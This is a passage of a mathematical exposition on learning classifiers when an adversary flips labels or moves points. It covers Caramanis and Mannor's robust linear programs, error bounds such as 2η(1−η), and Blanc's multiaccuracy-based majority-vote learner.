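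The criticism of mixing only two classifiers is therefore still valid, but the majority vote does better than the equal mixture that was meant to improve on it. When A, B and C are equally likely to be true, each corner region is truly − with probability 2/3, so the learner does best by always labeling it −, as the majority vote does. The equal mixture labels it − only two thirds of the time.

This does not contradict the linear program, which finds the best mixture of the feasible classifiers. The majority rule lies outside the class because it gives − to three separate corners of the plane, which no single line can do. In Caramanis and Mannor's setting, the learner may use only classifiers in the class.

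If the class also contained the majority rule, that rule would belong to F because it would contradict none of the observed labels. The program would then put all its weight on the majority rule, and the guaranteed error would fall from 4η/3 to η. Enlarging the feasible set can therefore help the learner, since each added classifier is one the learner can choose as well as one that might be the truth.

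A classifier that cannot be the true rule can still be a useful answer. Suppose that the observed labels are − in three regions of mass η/2 each, and that three classifiers each label a different pair of these regions + and the remaining region −. Outside the three regions they agree with the data. Each contradicts exactly η of the labels, and the best mixture of the three has a worst-case error of 2η/3. A fourth classifier in H labels all three regions + and agrees with the others elsewhere. It contradicts 3η/2 of the labels, so it is not feasible, yet it differs from each of the other three on a mass of only η/2. The program of Caramanis and Mannor excludes it because it gives weight only to feasible classifiers. Letting the weights αᵢ range over all of H, while keeping one constraint for each classifier in F, fixes this.

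### How large can the error become?

Caramanis and Mannor prove an upper bound that holds for the flip-only adversary and for the move-and-flip adversary: the error of the optimal mixture never exceeds

2η(1 − 1/|F|),

where |F| is the number of feasible classifiers.

To see why, let t be the true rule. The counting argument that limits the minimum-disagreement rule's error to 2η applies to any classifier that contradicts at most η of the data, so every feasible classifier is within 2η of t under either adversary. Suppose the learner chooses uniformly among the feasible classifiers. It picks t with probability 1/|F|, and otherwise its error is at most 2η. The optimal mixture's worst-case error is no larger than that of this uniform mixture.

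At a noise level of 10%, the bound is 10% for two feasible classifiers, 13.3% for three and 18% for ten. The three lines attain it exactly. As the feasible set grows, the bound approaches 2η, the figure for a fixed classifier, so it does not determine how much randomising still helps when there are many candidates.

For a lower bound, Caramanis and Mannor construct a class of equally plausible classifiers. They take a noise level η = p/q of at most one half and cut a disk with uniformly spread points into q equal wedges. Each of the q classifiers labels p consecutive wedges +, starting from a different wedge, and the rest −. Whichever classifier is true, the adversary flips all its + labels to −. This uses the whole budget, since p of the q wedges have mass η. The learner then sees − everywhere. Every classifier contradicts exactly η of the labels, so the data cannot distinguish them.

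For η = 2/5 there are five wedges, each with 20% of the mass, and every classifier gives + to two of them. Suppose the true classifier gives + to wedges 1 and 2.

| Wedges that the learner's classifier labels + | Wedges where it disagrees with the true rule | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | None | 0% |
| 2 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 40% |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 80% |
| 4 and 5 | 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 80% |
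| 5 and 1 | 2 and 5 | 40% |

Equal weights give an expected error of (0 + 40 + 80 + 80 + 40)/5 = 48%, barely better than the 50% error of labelling each point at random. Labelling every point − would give an error of 40%, but no classifier in the class does this.

The general calculation is short. Each of the p wedges that the true rule labels + is also labelled + by p of the q classifiers. A classifier chosen at random therefore shares p²/q of these wedges with the true rule on average. It misses the other p − p²/q and wrongly labels the same number of wedges +, so its expected error is

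(2/q)(p − p²/q) = 2η(1 − η).

No choice of weights guarantees an error below 2η(1 − η). The data look the same whichever of the q possible rules is true, so the learner outputs the same mixture in every case. Every classifier has an average distance of 2η(1 − η) from these rules, so every mixture does too, and at least one rule must lead to an error of 2η(1 − η) or more. If η is irrational, the adversary can use a fraction p/q just below η and force an error as close to 2η(1 − η) as it likes. The move-and-flip adversary can make the same flips, so the lower bound applies to it too.

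Blanc gets the same value from a simpler class, to show that a learner restricted to proper mixtures cannot reach the best possible error. The class has k classifiers on k equally likely points, and each classifier labels a different point + and the rest −. The noise level η is 1/k. The adversary flips the one + label, so the learner again sees only − labels. The learner's mixture must give some classifier a weight of at most 1/k. If that classifier is the correct one, the learner picks a wrong one with probability at least 1 − 1/k. Every wrong classifier errs on two points, which have total probability 2η, so the expected error is at least 2η(1 − η), or 18% at a noise level of 10%. The bound holds for any amount of data, even though the class has VC dimension 1 and even if the learner knows the location distribution. A learner that may use classifiers outside the class can get its error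 down to about η.

In this example the upper and lower bounds of Caramanis and Mannor coincide, because |F| = k = 1/η. With more than 1/η feasible classifiers a gap remains, but for the flip-only adversary the minimax theorem closes it. Suppose an opponent draws the true classifier from F according to any probability distribution. At each point x, let m(x) be the probability of the less likely label. Whatever the observed label at x, the drawn classifier contradicts it with probability at least m(x). Every classifier in F contradicts at most a fraction η of the labels, so the average of m(x) over the location distribution is at most η.

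Suppose the learner draws its own classifier independently, with the same odds as the opponent. The two draws disagree at x with probability 2m(x)(1 − m(x)). Because 2m(1 − m) is concave and increases until m = ½, the average of this probability is at most 2η(1 − η) for η up to one half. So whatever odds the opponent chooses, the learner has a reply with error at most 2η(1 − η). By the minimax theorem, a single mixture of classifiers then achieves this bound against every possible true rule.

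Against a flip-only adversary, the learner can therefore guarantee an error of at most the smaller of 2η(1 − 1/|F|) and 2η(1 − η), and the wedges show that 2η(1 − η) is the best general guarantee for proper mixtures. At a noise level of 10%, randomising within the class reduces the worst-case error from 20% to 18%. The reduction is much larger when only two or three classifiers are feasible. The argument for 2η(1 − η) assumes that the observed points follow the true location distribution, so it does not directly apply to an adversary that moves points.

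### Which labels should the adversary flip?

The adversary in this model knows the true rule, the location distribution, the class, η and the learner's method. Because the labels affect the learner's mixture only through F, the adversary's problem is to choose a feasible set. If α_h(F) is the weight that the learner gives to h when it faces F, the true error is

E(F) = Σ α_h(F) · μ{x : h(x) ≠ t(x)},

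with the sum over all h in F. The optimal strategy, as Caramanis and Mannor show, is any set of flips of mass at most η that produces the feasible set with the largest E(F). A best choice always exists, because a finite class has only finitely many subsets.

The adversary's budget limits which sets of feasible rules it can produce. Flipping a label inside the region where a false rule h disagrees with t reduces the number of labels that contradict h, while flipping one outside that region increases it. A rule at a distance d between η and 2η from the truth becomes feasible only if the adversary uses at least d − η of its budget inside the rule's disagreement region. A rule within η of the truth is feasible without any flips, but the adversary can exclude it by flipping labels outside that region.

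Excluding a rule can be worthwhile. In the earlier example with thresholds at 0, 1 and 3 and η = 15%, suppose that the threshold at 1 is true and that the learner chooses as follows. When all three thresholds are feasible, it puts weights ¾ and ¼ on those at 1 and 3. When only two are feasible, it tosses a fair coin between them.

| Labels flipped from + to − | Contradicted by threshold 0 | Contradicted by threshold 1 | Contradicted by threshold 3 | Feasible thresholds | True error |
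|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% | 20% | 0 and 1 | 5% |
| Between 1 and 1½ | 15% | 5% | 15% | 0, 1 and 3 | 5% |
| Between 1 and 2 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 1 and 3 | 10% |

Flipping the labels between 1 and 1½ makes the threshold at 3 feasible but does not raise the error, because the learner still puts most of its weight on the true rule. Flipping the labels all the way to 2 also makes the threshold at 0 infeasible. The learner then chooses with equal probability between the true rule and a rule at distance 20%, and its error doubles to 10%. In this example, the adversary's best strategy leaves a smaller feasible set than it could have produced.

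The answer changes if the learner uses the other optimal mixture for three candidates, the fair coin between the thresholds at 0 and 3. The adversary's best choice is then to flip the labels between 1 and 1½, which causes an error of 15%. When there are several optimal solutions, Caramanis and Mannor let the learner pick any of them. The choice does not affect the guarantee but can affect the true error. A careful learner would solve a second linear program that keeps u at its minimum and minimizes the average error over the feasible classifiers. In this example, the solution is the weights ¾ and ¼.

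## How should the learner choose when points can also be moved?

The linear program for the flip-only adversary depends on the distances between feasible classifiers, which the learner computes from the observed points. If the adversary can also move points, those distances become unreliable, so the learner no longer knows how much error a wrong choice would cause. The feasible set stays the same. The true rule still contradicts at most η of the data, and any classifier that contradicts no more than η could be the true one, since the adversary could have planted every point that contradicts it. The learner must consider each feasible classifier together with every location distribution that could have led to the data, and choose the mixture with the smallest worst-case error over all these combinations.

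### How heavy can a disagreement region be?

Suppose that h is the true rule, h′ is a rival, and D is the region where they disagree. On clean data, every point in D has the label that h gives it. The adversary alters at most a fraction η of the clean data, and any point of D that it leaves alone stays in D with its correct label. Let m be the observed mass in D whose labels agree with h. The untouched points of D have a mass of at most m, and the altered ones have a mass of at most η, so the true weight of D satisfies

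μ(D) ≤ m + η.

Caramanis and Mannor prove this bound and show that it is tight, so D's true weight can be as much as m + η, given what the learner sees. Let w be the mass of the observed points that contradict h. If h is true, all of these points are false, and each may have replaced a point of D. The adversary may have used the remaining η − w of its budget to move points out of D to places where their labels look correct. Returning both groups to D gives it a weight of m + η. The printed proof returns only the contradicted points, so the second group must be added to reach the full bound. The only other limit on D's weight is 100%.

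Labels in D that agree with h contradict h′. So if h′ is feasible, m is at most η and D has weight at most 2η, which is the general upper bound from the previous section.

### Two thresholds

With two feasible classifiers, h₁ and h₂, let m₁ be the observed mass in D that supports h₁ and m₂ the mass that supports h₂. If h₁ is true, D may weigh m₁ + η, and the learner is wrong there whenever it picks h₂. If h₂ is true, D may weigh m₂ + η, and the learner is wrong there whenever it picks h₁. As long as neither weight exceeds 100%, the worst-case error is

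max{α₂(m₁ + η), α₁(m₂ + η)}.

It is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

α₁ = (m₁ + η)/(m₁ + m₂ + 2η) and α₂ = (m₂ + η)/(m₁ + m₂ + 2η).

The learner should choose the classifier with more support with higher probability. Against a flip-only adversary, the learner tosses a fair coin however the labels in D divide, because D has the same weight whichever classifier is true. When points can also be moved, labels that support h₂ increase the weight D could have if h₂ is true, and therefore the error that wrongly choosing h₁ could cause.

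In the familiar example, points are uniform from −5 to 5, the true threshold h₁ is at 0, its rival h₂ is at 1, and η = 10%. The adversary flips every label between 0 and 1, so the learner sees 10% of the mass there, all labelled −. As before, the interval may hold up to 10% of the mass if h₁ is true and up to 20% if h₂ is true. The learner minimises max{10α₂, 20α₁}, in percentage points, which gives the weights α₁ = 1/3 and α₂ = 2/3. Since h₁ is true and the interval actually holds 10% of the mass, the true error is 2/3 of 10%, or 6.7%. A learner that knew the adversary could only flip labels would have an error of 5%. Caramanis and Mannor print the objective with its indices swapped, as max{10α₁, 20α₂}, but the weights and error they report are correct.

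Other corruptions at the same noise level do less damage:

| What the adversary does between 0 and 1 | Mass supporting h₁ | Mass supporting h₂ | Weight on h₂ | True error | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0% | 1/3 | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Flips half of the labels | 5% | 5% | 1/2 | 5% | 7.5% |
| Moves all the points elsewhere, keeping their labels | 0% | 0% | 1/2 | 5% | 5% |
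| Flips all the labels | 0% | 10% | 2/3 | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The guaranteed error is the largest error the learner could have, given the data it sees, and the true error is its actual error in this example. Emptying the interval harms the learner less than flipping the labels inside it, because flipped labels also count as support for h₂. The most damaging corruption in the table moves no points. It causes an error above 5% only because the learner must allow for the possibility that points have moved.

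A trustworthy sample of unlabelled points would remove that uncertainty. The learner would know that the interval contains 10% of the probability, and could go back to predicting with a fair coin, which gives 5% error. Blanc shows that for learners that may use any randomised classifier, knowing the location distribution lowers the optimal error from 3η/2 to η.

### From infinitely many constraints to an ordinary linear program

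When more than two classifiers are feasible, the same altered mass can count toward the error of several of them at once. For example, if the true threshold is 0, the thresholds at 1 and 3 both misclassify a point between 0 and 1. Caramanis and Mannor therefore divide the space into cells. If hⱼ is the true classifier, each set S of other feasible classifiers has a cell containing the points where the classifiers in S disagree with hⱼ and the rest agree with it. At any point in that cell, a mixture with weights αᵢ errs with probability Σ αᵢ, summed over i in S.

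Let mᵢⱼ be the observed mass where hᵢ and hⱼ disagree and the label agrees with hⱼ, and let ξ_S be the extra mass that may really belong in cell S. If hⱼ is true, the worst-case error is

Σᵢ αᵢmᵢⱼ + max Σ_S ξ_S (Σ_{i in S} αᵢ).

The maximum is over all ways of distributing the extra mass. No ξ_S may be negative, their sum may not exceed η, a cell that contains no points gets no mass, and no disagreement region may end up above 100%. The learner wants the smallest u that is at least as large as this maximum for every feasible hⱼ. Since the extra mass can be spread in infinitely many ways, u must satisfy infinitely many constraints.

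This is a robust linear program, meaning that its constraints must hold for all values of some unknown quantities within a given set. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) explain in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* that if linear inequalities define the set, the problem is equivalent to an ordinary linear program. The conversion uses the fact that every linear maximisation problem with a finite optimum has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015) break the conversion into three steps in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*: write each constraint in terms of its worst case, replace the inner maximum with the dual minimum, and remove the minimisation operator.

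Leave aside the 100% limits for a moment. The inner problem is then to spread a mass of η over the cells so that it does the most harm. Its dual is to find the smallest value of ηp for which p is at least Σ_{i in S} αᵢ in every cell that contains points. The constraint on u now has the form "u is at least the smallest such value". That is true exactly when some permitted p gives a value no larger than u, so p can simply become another variable that the program chooses. The result is

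minimise u
subject to u ≥ Σᵢ αᵢmᵢⱼ + ηpⱼ for every j,
pⱼ ≥ Σ_{i in S} αᵢ for every j and every cell S that contains points,
Σᵢ αᵢ = 1, and αᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

At the optimum, pⱼ can be read as the mixture's highest probability of error at any single point if hⱼ is true. In the worst case, all the mass of uncertain origin belongs where the mixture is most likely to err.

The 100% limits add one more dual variable for each pair of classifiers. They matter only for η above 50%, because mᵢⱼ never exceeds η. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of feasible classifiers. Gorissen and colleagues describe an alternative to duality in which the learner solves the problem for a few scenarios, adds a scenario in which the solution violates a constraint, and repeats until there are no such scenarios.

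The program is sometimes too conservative when there are three or more candidates, because it limits each disagreement region to 100% but not their total. Suppose η is 40% and, if hⱼ is true, two rivals disagree with it on separate regions, each holding 40% of the observed mass with labels that agree with hⱼ. The program allows one region to grow to 80% while the other stays at 40%, even though some of the extra mass would have to come from the other region. The learner's guarantee is still valid, but a tighter one might be possible.

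The earlier example with thresholds at 0, 1 and 3 shows how the program differs from its flip-only version. Again η is 15%, and the learner observes − up to 1½ and + beyond it. Write a, b and c for the weights on the three thresholds. In percentage points, the constraints are

u ≥ 15b + 30c (if the threshold at 0 is true),
u ≥ 10a + 15c + 15 max(a, c) (if the threshold at 1 is true),
u ≥ 30a + 20b (if the threshold at 3 is true).

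In the middle case, where the threshold at 1 is true, the labels the learner sees are correct. The learner sees 10% of the mass between 0 and 1, where only the threshold at 0 errs, and 15% between 1 and 3, where only the threshold at 3 errs. The adversary may also have moved another 15% out of whichever interval the mixture handles worse. The best weights on the thresholds at 0, 1 and 3 are a = 0.36, b = 0.24 and c = 0.40, which guarantee an error of at most 15.6%. When the adversary could only flip labels, a fair coin between the outer thresholds guaranteed at most 15%. Now that the adversary can also move points, the coin's error can reach 20%, because the middle threshold may be true and one of the intervals may hold more mass than the learner sees.

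### The adversary's best corruption

The adversary knows how the learner will respond to any data. If it can only flip labels, it has finitely many outcomes to compare, because the learner's mixture depends only on the feasible set. When it can also move points, the mixture also depends on the masses mᵢⱼ, which the adversary can vary continuously. According to Caramanis and Mannor, its best strategy is to find the combination of feasible set and masses that leads to the highest true error, among those it can produce by altering at most η of the data, and then produce any data that match that combination.

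This optimisation problem is harder than the learner's because the true error is not linear in the masses and can jump when a classifier enters or leaves the feasible set. Caramanis and Mannor state that a best corruption always exists, but the jumps leave some doubt about that. A classifier becomes infeasible only when it contradicts strictly more than η of the data, so the adversary may be able to approach the highest error without reaching it.

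The example with thresholds at 0 and 1 can be solved by hand. The true error is α₂ times 10%, so the adversary wants the learner to put as much weight as possible on h₂, which means lowering m₁ and raising m₂. Flipping a label between 0 and 1 does both, while moving a point into or out of the interval does only one. The adversary should therefore flip labels there first, and bring in points from elsewhere only when it has none left to flip. With η in per cent, this gives four ranges.

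- **η below 5.** At least 10 − η of the mass in the interval still supports h₁. This is more than η, so h₂ is not feasible and the error is 0.
- **η from 5 to 10.** The adversary flips η of the labels, leaving m₁ = 10 − η and m₂ = η. The learner's weight on h₂ is 2η/(10 + 2η), and the true error is 10η/(5 + η).
- **η from 10 to 50.** The adversary flips all the labels in the interval and moves in a further η − 10 of mass, labelled −. Now m₁ = 0 and m₂ = η, so the weight on h₂ is 2η/3η = 2/3 and the true error stays at 20/3.
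- **η above 50.** The same corruption is still optimal, but the weight of the interval if h₂ is true would be 2η, which is more than 100. The learner minimises max{ηα₂, 100α₁} instead. This gives α₂ = 100/(100 + η) and a true error of 1000/(100 + η).

These formulas match the curve that Caramanis and Mannor plot. The guaranteed error below is the error the learner calculates from the data the adversary produces.

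| η | Weight on h₂ | True error | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 7.5% | 60% | 6% | 6% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 25% | 66.7% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 6.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 57.1% | 5.7% | 42.9% |
| 100% | 50% | 5% | 50% |

The flip-only adversary causes an error of 5% at every noise level from 5% upwards. The adversary that can also move points is therefore just as harmful at noise levels of 5% and 100%, and more harmful in between.

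### Why a stronger adversary can cause less error

As the noise level η rises above 50%, the true error falls, even though the adversary can still do everything it could at 50%, including producing exactly the same data. The error falls because the learner knows η and responds to those data differently.

The learner balances two risks. If h₂ is true, the interval may hold up to 100% of the clean probability mass, and this risk stops growing once η reaches 50%. If h₁ is true, the interval may hold up to η of the mass, and this risk keeps growing with η. The learner therefore shifts weight back towards h₁, which happens to be the true rule. The adversary's additional power does not change the clean distribution, in which the interval still holds 10% of the mass. The guaranteed error measures the far higher error that would occur if the interval held as much mass as the learner must allow for.

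A higher η can lower the worst-case error of Caramanis and Mannor's learner, although they write that this error, unlike the true error, never falls as η rises. For given data, a higher η adds classifiers to the feasible set and location distributions to those the learner must consider, so the worst case for any particular mixture cannot improve. The learner's best worst-case error therefore cannot fall if it can choose from the same mixtures at every η. But their learner may use only feasible classifiers, so a higher η gives it more mixtures to choose from. In the previous section's example of a useful but infeasible classifier, with regions of 5% each, the worst-case error against a flip-only adversary falls from 6.7% to 5% as η rises from 10% to 15%, because the fourth classifier becomes available. Letting the learner put weight on any classifier in the class prevents this.

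When several mixtures share the best worst-case error, a second linear program can choose among them, as in the previous section. Gorissen and colleagues credit Iancu and Trichakis with this remedy for robust optimisation in general. The second program would not help with the two thresholds, because only one pair of weights is optimal, so the learner can reduce its error in one case only by accepting a higher worst-case error.

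### Choosing η when it is unknown

In practice, the learner seldom knows η. It can instead treat η as a design parameter, as Caramanis and Mannor suggest, and solve the program for a level η̃ that it chooses. In robust optimisation, Bertsimas and colleagues call such a parameter a budget of uncertainty, which the designer sets by balancing performance against protection.

The learner can tell that η̃ is too low if every classifier contradicts more than a fraction η̃ of the labels, since the feasible set is then empty, but it cannot tell that η̃ is too high, because the adversary's changes may be undetectable. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) makes a similar point about Huber contamination, where no method can identify the fraction of outliers because the outliers may have any distribution.

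The threshold example shows why the choice matters. Suppose the true threshold is 0 and the data are either clean or have every label between 0 and 1 flipped.

| Assumed level η̃ | Guaranteed error | True error on clean data | True error if all labels from 0 to 1 are flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 12% | 4% | 6% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 5.5% |

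If η̃ is below 10%, the learner relies entirely on the threshold that the labels support. If an adversary has flipped those labels, the learner's error is 10% and its guarantee of 0% fails, because the guarantee holds only when η̃ is at least the real noise level. Raising η̃ from 10% to 50% barely changes the true error, whether or not the labels were flipped, but it quadruples the worst-case error that the learner must report. A learner that must report a reliable error bound therefore has more reason to avoid an excessive η̃ than one that only needs a good classifier.

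Caramanis and Mannor recommend plotting the error against η̃ and looking for the levels at which it jumps, such as 10% here. Their claim that the optimal mixture approaches equal weights as the noise level rises can be false here, as it was against the flip-only adversary. With thresholds at 0, 1 and 3 and no limit on the corruption, equal weights give a worst-case error of 66.7%, while choosing 0 or 3 with equal probability gives 50%.

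A learner can also do without η̃. The minimum-disagreement rule doesn't use η, yet its error is at most 2η. Blanc's learner for malicious noise outputs a single randomised classifier whose guarantee holds for every η. So Caramanis and Mannor's remark that a learner is powerless without knowing η applies to the approach of listing feasible classifiers, not to learning in general.

*Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a general way to remove the need to know η when estimating parameters and distributions. The method runs an existing algorithm at a series of assumed levels and draws a ball around each estimate, with a radius equal to the error the algorithm guarantees at that level. It then finds the lowest level for which this ball and those for all higher levels all have a point in common. Any such point has an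 error of at most about twice the algorithm's guarantee at the true level. A simpler version, which only compares pairs of estimates, raises the factor to three. For the classifiers here, even a factor of two would turn the flip-only guarantee of 2η(1 − η) into nearly 4η at low noise levels, which is worse than the minimum-disagreement rule achieves without knowing η.

Finding a good answer without η is easier than certifying how good it is. Luo and Gao study this for the mean of a normal distribution, estimated from n observations of which a fraction ε are outliers. The sample median has an error of order 1/√n + ε, and computing it does not require ε. But if the statistician knows only that ε is at most 5%, any interval that reliably contains the mean must have a length of order

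1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

This is true even if the data are clean. Halving the 1/√n term takes four times as many observations, whereas halving the 1/√(log n) term requires raising n to the fourth power. In *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) find the same gap for high-dimensional means and give evidence that a broad class of efficient algorithms cannot achieve even the best possible certificate. Likewise, in classification, the minimum-disagreement rule keeps its error below 2η for every η, but the learner cannot calculate a numerical bound on that error without assuming an upper limit for η.

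## Can a learner do better by stepping outside the allowed classifiers?

When an adversary can only flip labels, the lowest error that a mixture of classifiers from the class can guarantee in general is 2η(1 − η). A learner that may output any randomised classifier can guarantee η, which is just over half as much when η is small. With unlimited data, the learner can do this by copying the labels it sees.

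### The label-copying rule

Let q(x) be the fraction of observed labels at x that are +. Without using the class of allowed classifiers, the learner labels x as + with probability q(x) and as − otherwise. This is equivalent to copying the label of a random training example at x.

Suppose that the adversary has flipped a fraction r(x) of the labels at x. The learner errs at x exactly when it copies a flipped label, which happens with probability r(x). The adversary has not moved any points, so fresh points fall where the training points did, and

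error = average of r(x) over the location distribution = fraction of labels flipped ≤ η.

The random choice matters wherever the observed labels are mixed. A learner that always predicts the more common label at x is wrong wherever r(x) is above one half. The adversary can push that learner's error close to 2η by flipping slightly more than half of the labels in a region of mass just under 2η.

### Why no learner can guarantee less than η

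Suppose that the class contains two rules, c₀ and c₁, that disagree on a region of mass 2η. The adversary flips half of the labels at each point of this region, so the learner sees the same evenly mixed labels whichever rule is true. Let p(x) be the probability with which the learner then labels x as +. At each disputed point one rule gives + and the other −, so the learner's probabilities of error under the two rules are p(x) and 1 − p(x), in one order or the other. They add up to 1, and so over the whole region

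(error if c₀ is true) + (error if c₁ is true) ≥ 2η.

At least one of the two errors is η or more. The argument holds for any p, so it covers every classifier, inside or outside the class. Bshouty and colleagues gave this lower bound for randomised classifiers in 2002.

Any class with two rules that agree on one point and disagree on another meets the requirement when the location distribution puts mass 2η on the point where they disagree and the rest on the point where they agree. If the location distribution is fixed and no two rules are exactly 2η apart, the same argument gives a lower bound of half the largest distance between two rules that is at most 2η.

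### The price of staying inside the class

In Blanc's class, each classifier labels a different point + and the rest −, and no mixture of these classifiers can guarantee an error below 2η(1 − η). With ten equally likely points and η = 10%, that is 18%. The adversary flips the only + label, so the learner sees − everywhere. If the learner predicts − everywhere, it is wrong only at the true + point, and its error is 10%. A mixture does worse because every classifier in the class labels some point +, and if that is the wrong point, the classifier is wrong both there and at the true + point.

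The previous section's wedges give the same value, and this class is in effect the wedge construction with a single + wedge for each classifier. Since some mixture always achieves 2η(1 − η), the worst-case price of staying inside the class is

2η(1 − η) − η = η(1 − 2η).

This difference is 8 percentage points when the noise level η is 10% and peaks at 12.5 points when η is 25%. It falls to zero at 50%, where tossing a fair coin at every point is already optimal.

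The classifier that labels everything − is a fixed one, so in this example the learner gains by leaving the class and has no need to randomise. With a single heavy point it is the other way round: a coin toss between two classifiers in the class achieves η, and no fixed classifier does. Guaranteeing η in general takes both freedoms, as the worst-case errors show, with their values at η = 10% in brackets:

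| What the learner may output | One fixed classifier | A randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Only classifiers in the class, or mixtures of them | 2η (20%) | 2η(1 − η) (18%) |
| Any classifier | 2η (20%) | η (10%) |

### From copying labels to imitating them

The copying rule needs many labels at every point. In a finite sample from a continuous distribution, no point appears twice, and a new point matches none of the sampled ones. A learner could memorise the labels in its sample, but that would not help it label any other point.

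Fortunately, the learner does not have to match the labels point by point. It is enough to match them on average, as measured by each classifier in the class. Code the labels as +1 and −1, and let g(x) be the learner's average label at x, so that a 75% probability of + gives g(x) = ½. The learner's classifier is τ-multiaccurate for the class H if

E[c(x)(y − g(x))] ≤ τ for every c in H,

where (x, y) is an observed example. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*, describe this as imitation: the learner generates labels that no classifier in H can distinguish from the real ones. They bound the absolute value of the expectation, but Blanc's one-sided version is enough here. The copying rule satisfies it with τ = 0 for every class, because its g(x) is the average observed label at x.

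The idea comes from complexity theory, and researchers in algorithmic fairness later adopted it. If H contains both the indicator function of a group of people and its negative, multiaccuracy requires the average prediction for the group to be close to the group's average label. The guarantee is weaker for small groups, since the allowed difference is τ divided by the group's share of the population.

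Blanc proves that multiaccuracy is equivalent to optimal learning from flipped labels. For two labels a and b coded as ±1, the expression (1 − ab)/2 is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Hence, for any c in H,

error of the learner if c is true = (1 − E[c(x)g(x)])/2,
share of observed labels that c contradicts = (1 − E[c(x)y])/2.

Call the second quantity η(c). It is the lowest noise level at which a flip-only adversary could have produced the data if c were true. Subtracting the two lines gives

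(error if c is true) − η(c) = ½ E[c(x)(y − g(x))].

A classifier is 2ε-multiaccurate exactly when its error is at most η(c) + ε for every c in H that could be the true rule. The true rule is in H and contradicts at most a fraction η of the labels, so the learner's error is at most η + ε.

This condition is stricter than requiring an error of at most η at one known noise level. Suppose the two classifiers are the thresholds at 0 and 1, the threshold at 0 is true, the data are clean, and η is 10%. A learner that chooses between them with a fair coin has an error of 5% whichever is true, which is within the 10% limit. But this learner is not multiaccurate with τ = 0, because the threshold at 0 matches every label, so the learner's error against it would have to be zero.

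A multiaccurate classifier may still be useless for predicting the observed labels. In an example adapted from Casacuberta and colleagues, each object consists of three random bits, each + or −, and the rules in the class depend only on how many bits are +. The true rule gives the majority of the three bits. The adversary replaces every label with the third bit, which changes 25% of the labels. A classifier that outputs the first bit is perfectly multiaccurate, because every rule in the class depends on the first and third bits in the same way. It matches the observed labels only half of the time, yet its error against the true rule is 25%, equal to the noise level. Minimum disagreement would do better here because it would select the majority rule, which contradicts the fewest labels.

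A multiaccurate predictor can compete with the best classifier in H at predicting the observed labels if it is also calibrated, as *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) shows. Calibration means that among the points to which the predictor assigns probability p of +, a fraction p have the observed label +. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, prove that unless the family of tests is very large, achieving both properties takes more examples if the learner must assign each point one fixed probability than if it can draw that probability at random. Calibration is unnecessary when the goal is only to learn the true rule and the only corruption is flipped labels.

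### Learning by majority vote

Blanc constructs a multiaccurate classifier from a finite sample by taking majority votes among classifiers in H. A small change to the previous section's proof for mixtures shows why voting helps. In that proof, the opponent picks a feasible rule at random, with probabilities the learner knows, and the learner draws a classifier with the same probabilities. Suppose the learner instead predicts the more likely label at each point x, which is the majority vote of the classifiers weighted by those probabilities. It then errs at x with probability m(x), the probability of the less likely label, and the average of m(x) is at most η. The minimax theorem then gives a mixture of such votes with error at most η against every feasible rule.

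Blanc's own argument avoids the feasible set, and with it η, by working with the multiaccuracy condition. Suppose the opponent draws c from any distribution over H, and let a(x) be the average of c(x). The majority vote v(x) is the sign of a(x). At a point with observed label y, the average of c(x)(y − v(x)) is

a(x)y − |a(x)|,

which is never positive, whatever the observed label. So for any odds the learner has a reply that satisfies the condition on average.

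A vote among all the classifiers in H could be too complicated to learn from a limited sample. Blanc therefore draws k classifiers with the given odds and lets only those vote, which adds at most 1/√k to the error. In the class with ten points and one + per classifier, a few votes remove most of the excess error. With equal odds, the error falls from 18% for a single draw to 12.2% for the majority of three and 10.7% for the majority of five, because several draws seldom put their + on the same point.

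The algorithm finds suitable odds step by step:

1. Put all the weight on an arbitrary classifier in H.
2. Form a randomised classifier that draws k classifiers with the current weights and takes their majority vote.
3. Find the c in H with the largest average of c(x)(y − g(x)) over the sample. This is the classifier that best distinguishes the learner's labels from the observed ones.
4. If that average is small enough, stop. Otherwise shift some weight to c and return to step 2.

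Step 3 is a minimum-disagreement problem with unequally weighted examples. Each example has weight 1 − y·g(x), which is twice the probability that the current classifier gives it a label other than the observed one. Examples whose observed labels the classifier already reproduces therefore get little weight. Any program that finds the classifier with the fewest disagreements can carry out this step on suitably resampled data.

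Blanc shows that these steps follow the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way to minimise a convex function, and uses this to bound the number of rounds. Votes among k classifiers from a class of finite VC dimension also form a class of finite VC dimension, so results on a large enough sample hold approximately on fresh points. The learner is guaranteed an error of at most η + ε, even under nasty classification noise, where the adversary sees the whole sample before flipping any labels.

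### Does the learner need to know η?

Neither the copying rule nor Blanc's algorithm uses η. If an adversary that could corrupt 10% of the labels corrupts only 2%, the copying rule has an error of 2%. Caramanis and Mannor's linear program uses η as a single cut-off for all classifiers, whereas the multiaccuracy condition sets a separate limit η(c) for each classifier, which the learner can determine from the data.

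Knowing η can still help on particular data. In the threshold example with η = 10% and the true threshold at 0, the errors are:

| Labels flipped between 0 and 1 | Copying rule | Caramanis and Mannor's program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% |
| Half | 5% | 5% |
| All | 10% | 5% |

The program limits the damage in the last case because it uses both the class and η, while the copying rule follows the false labels.

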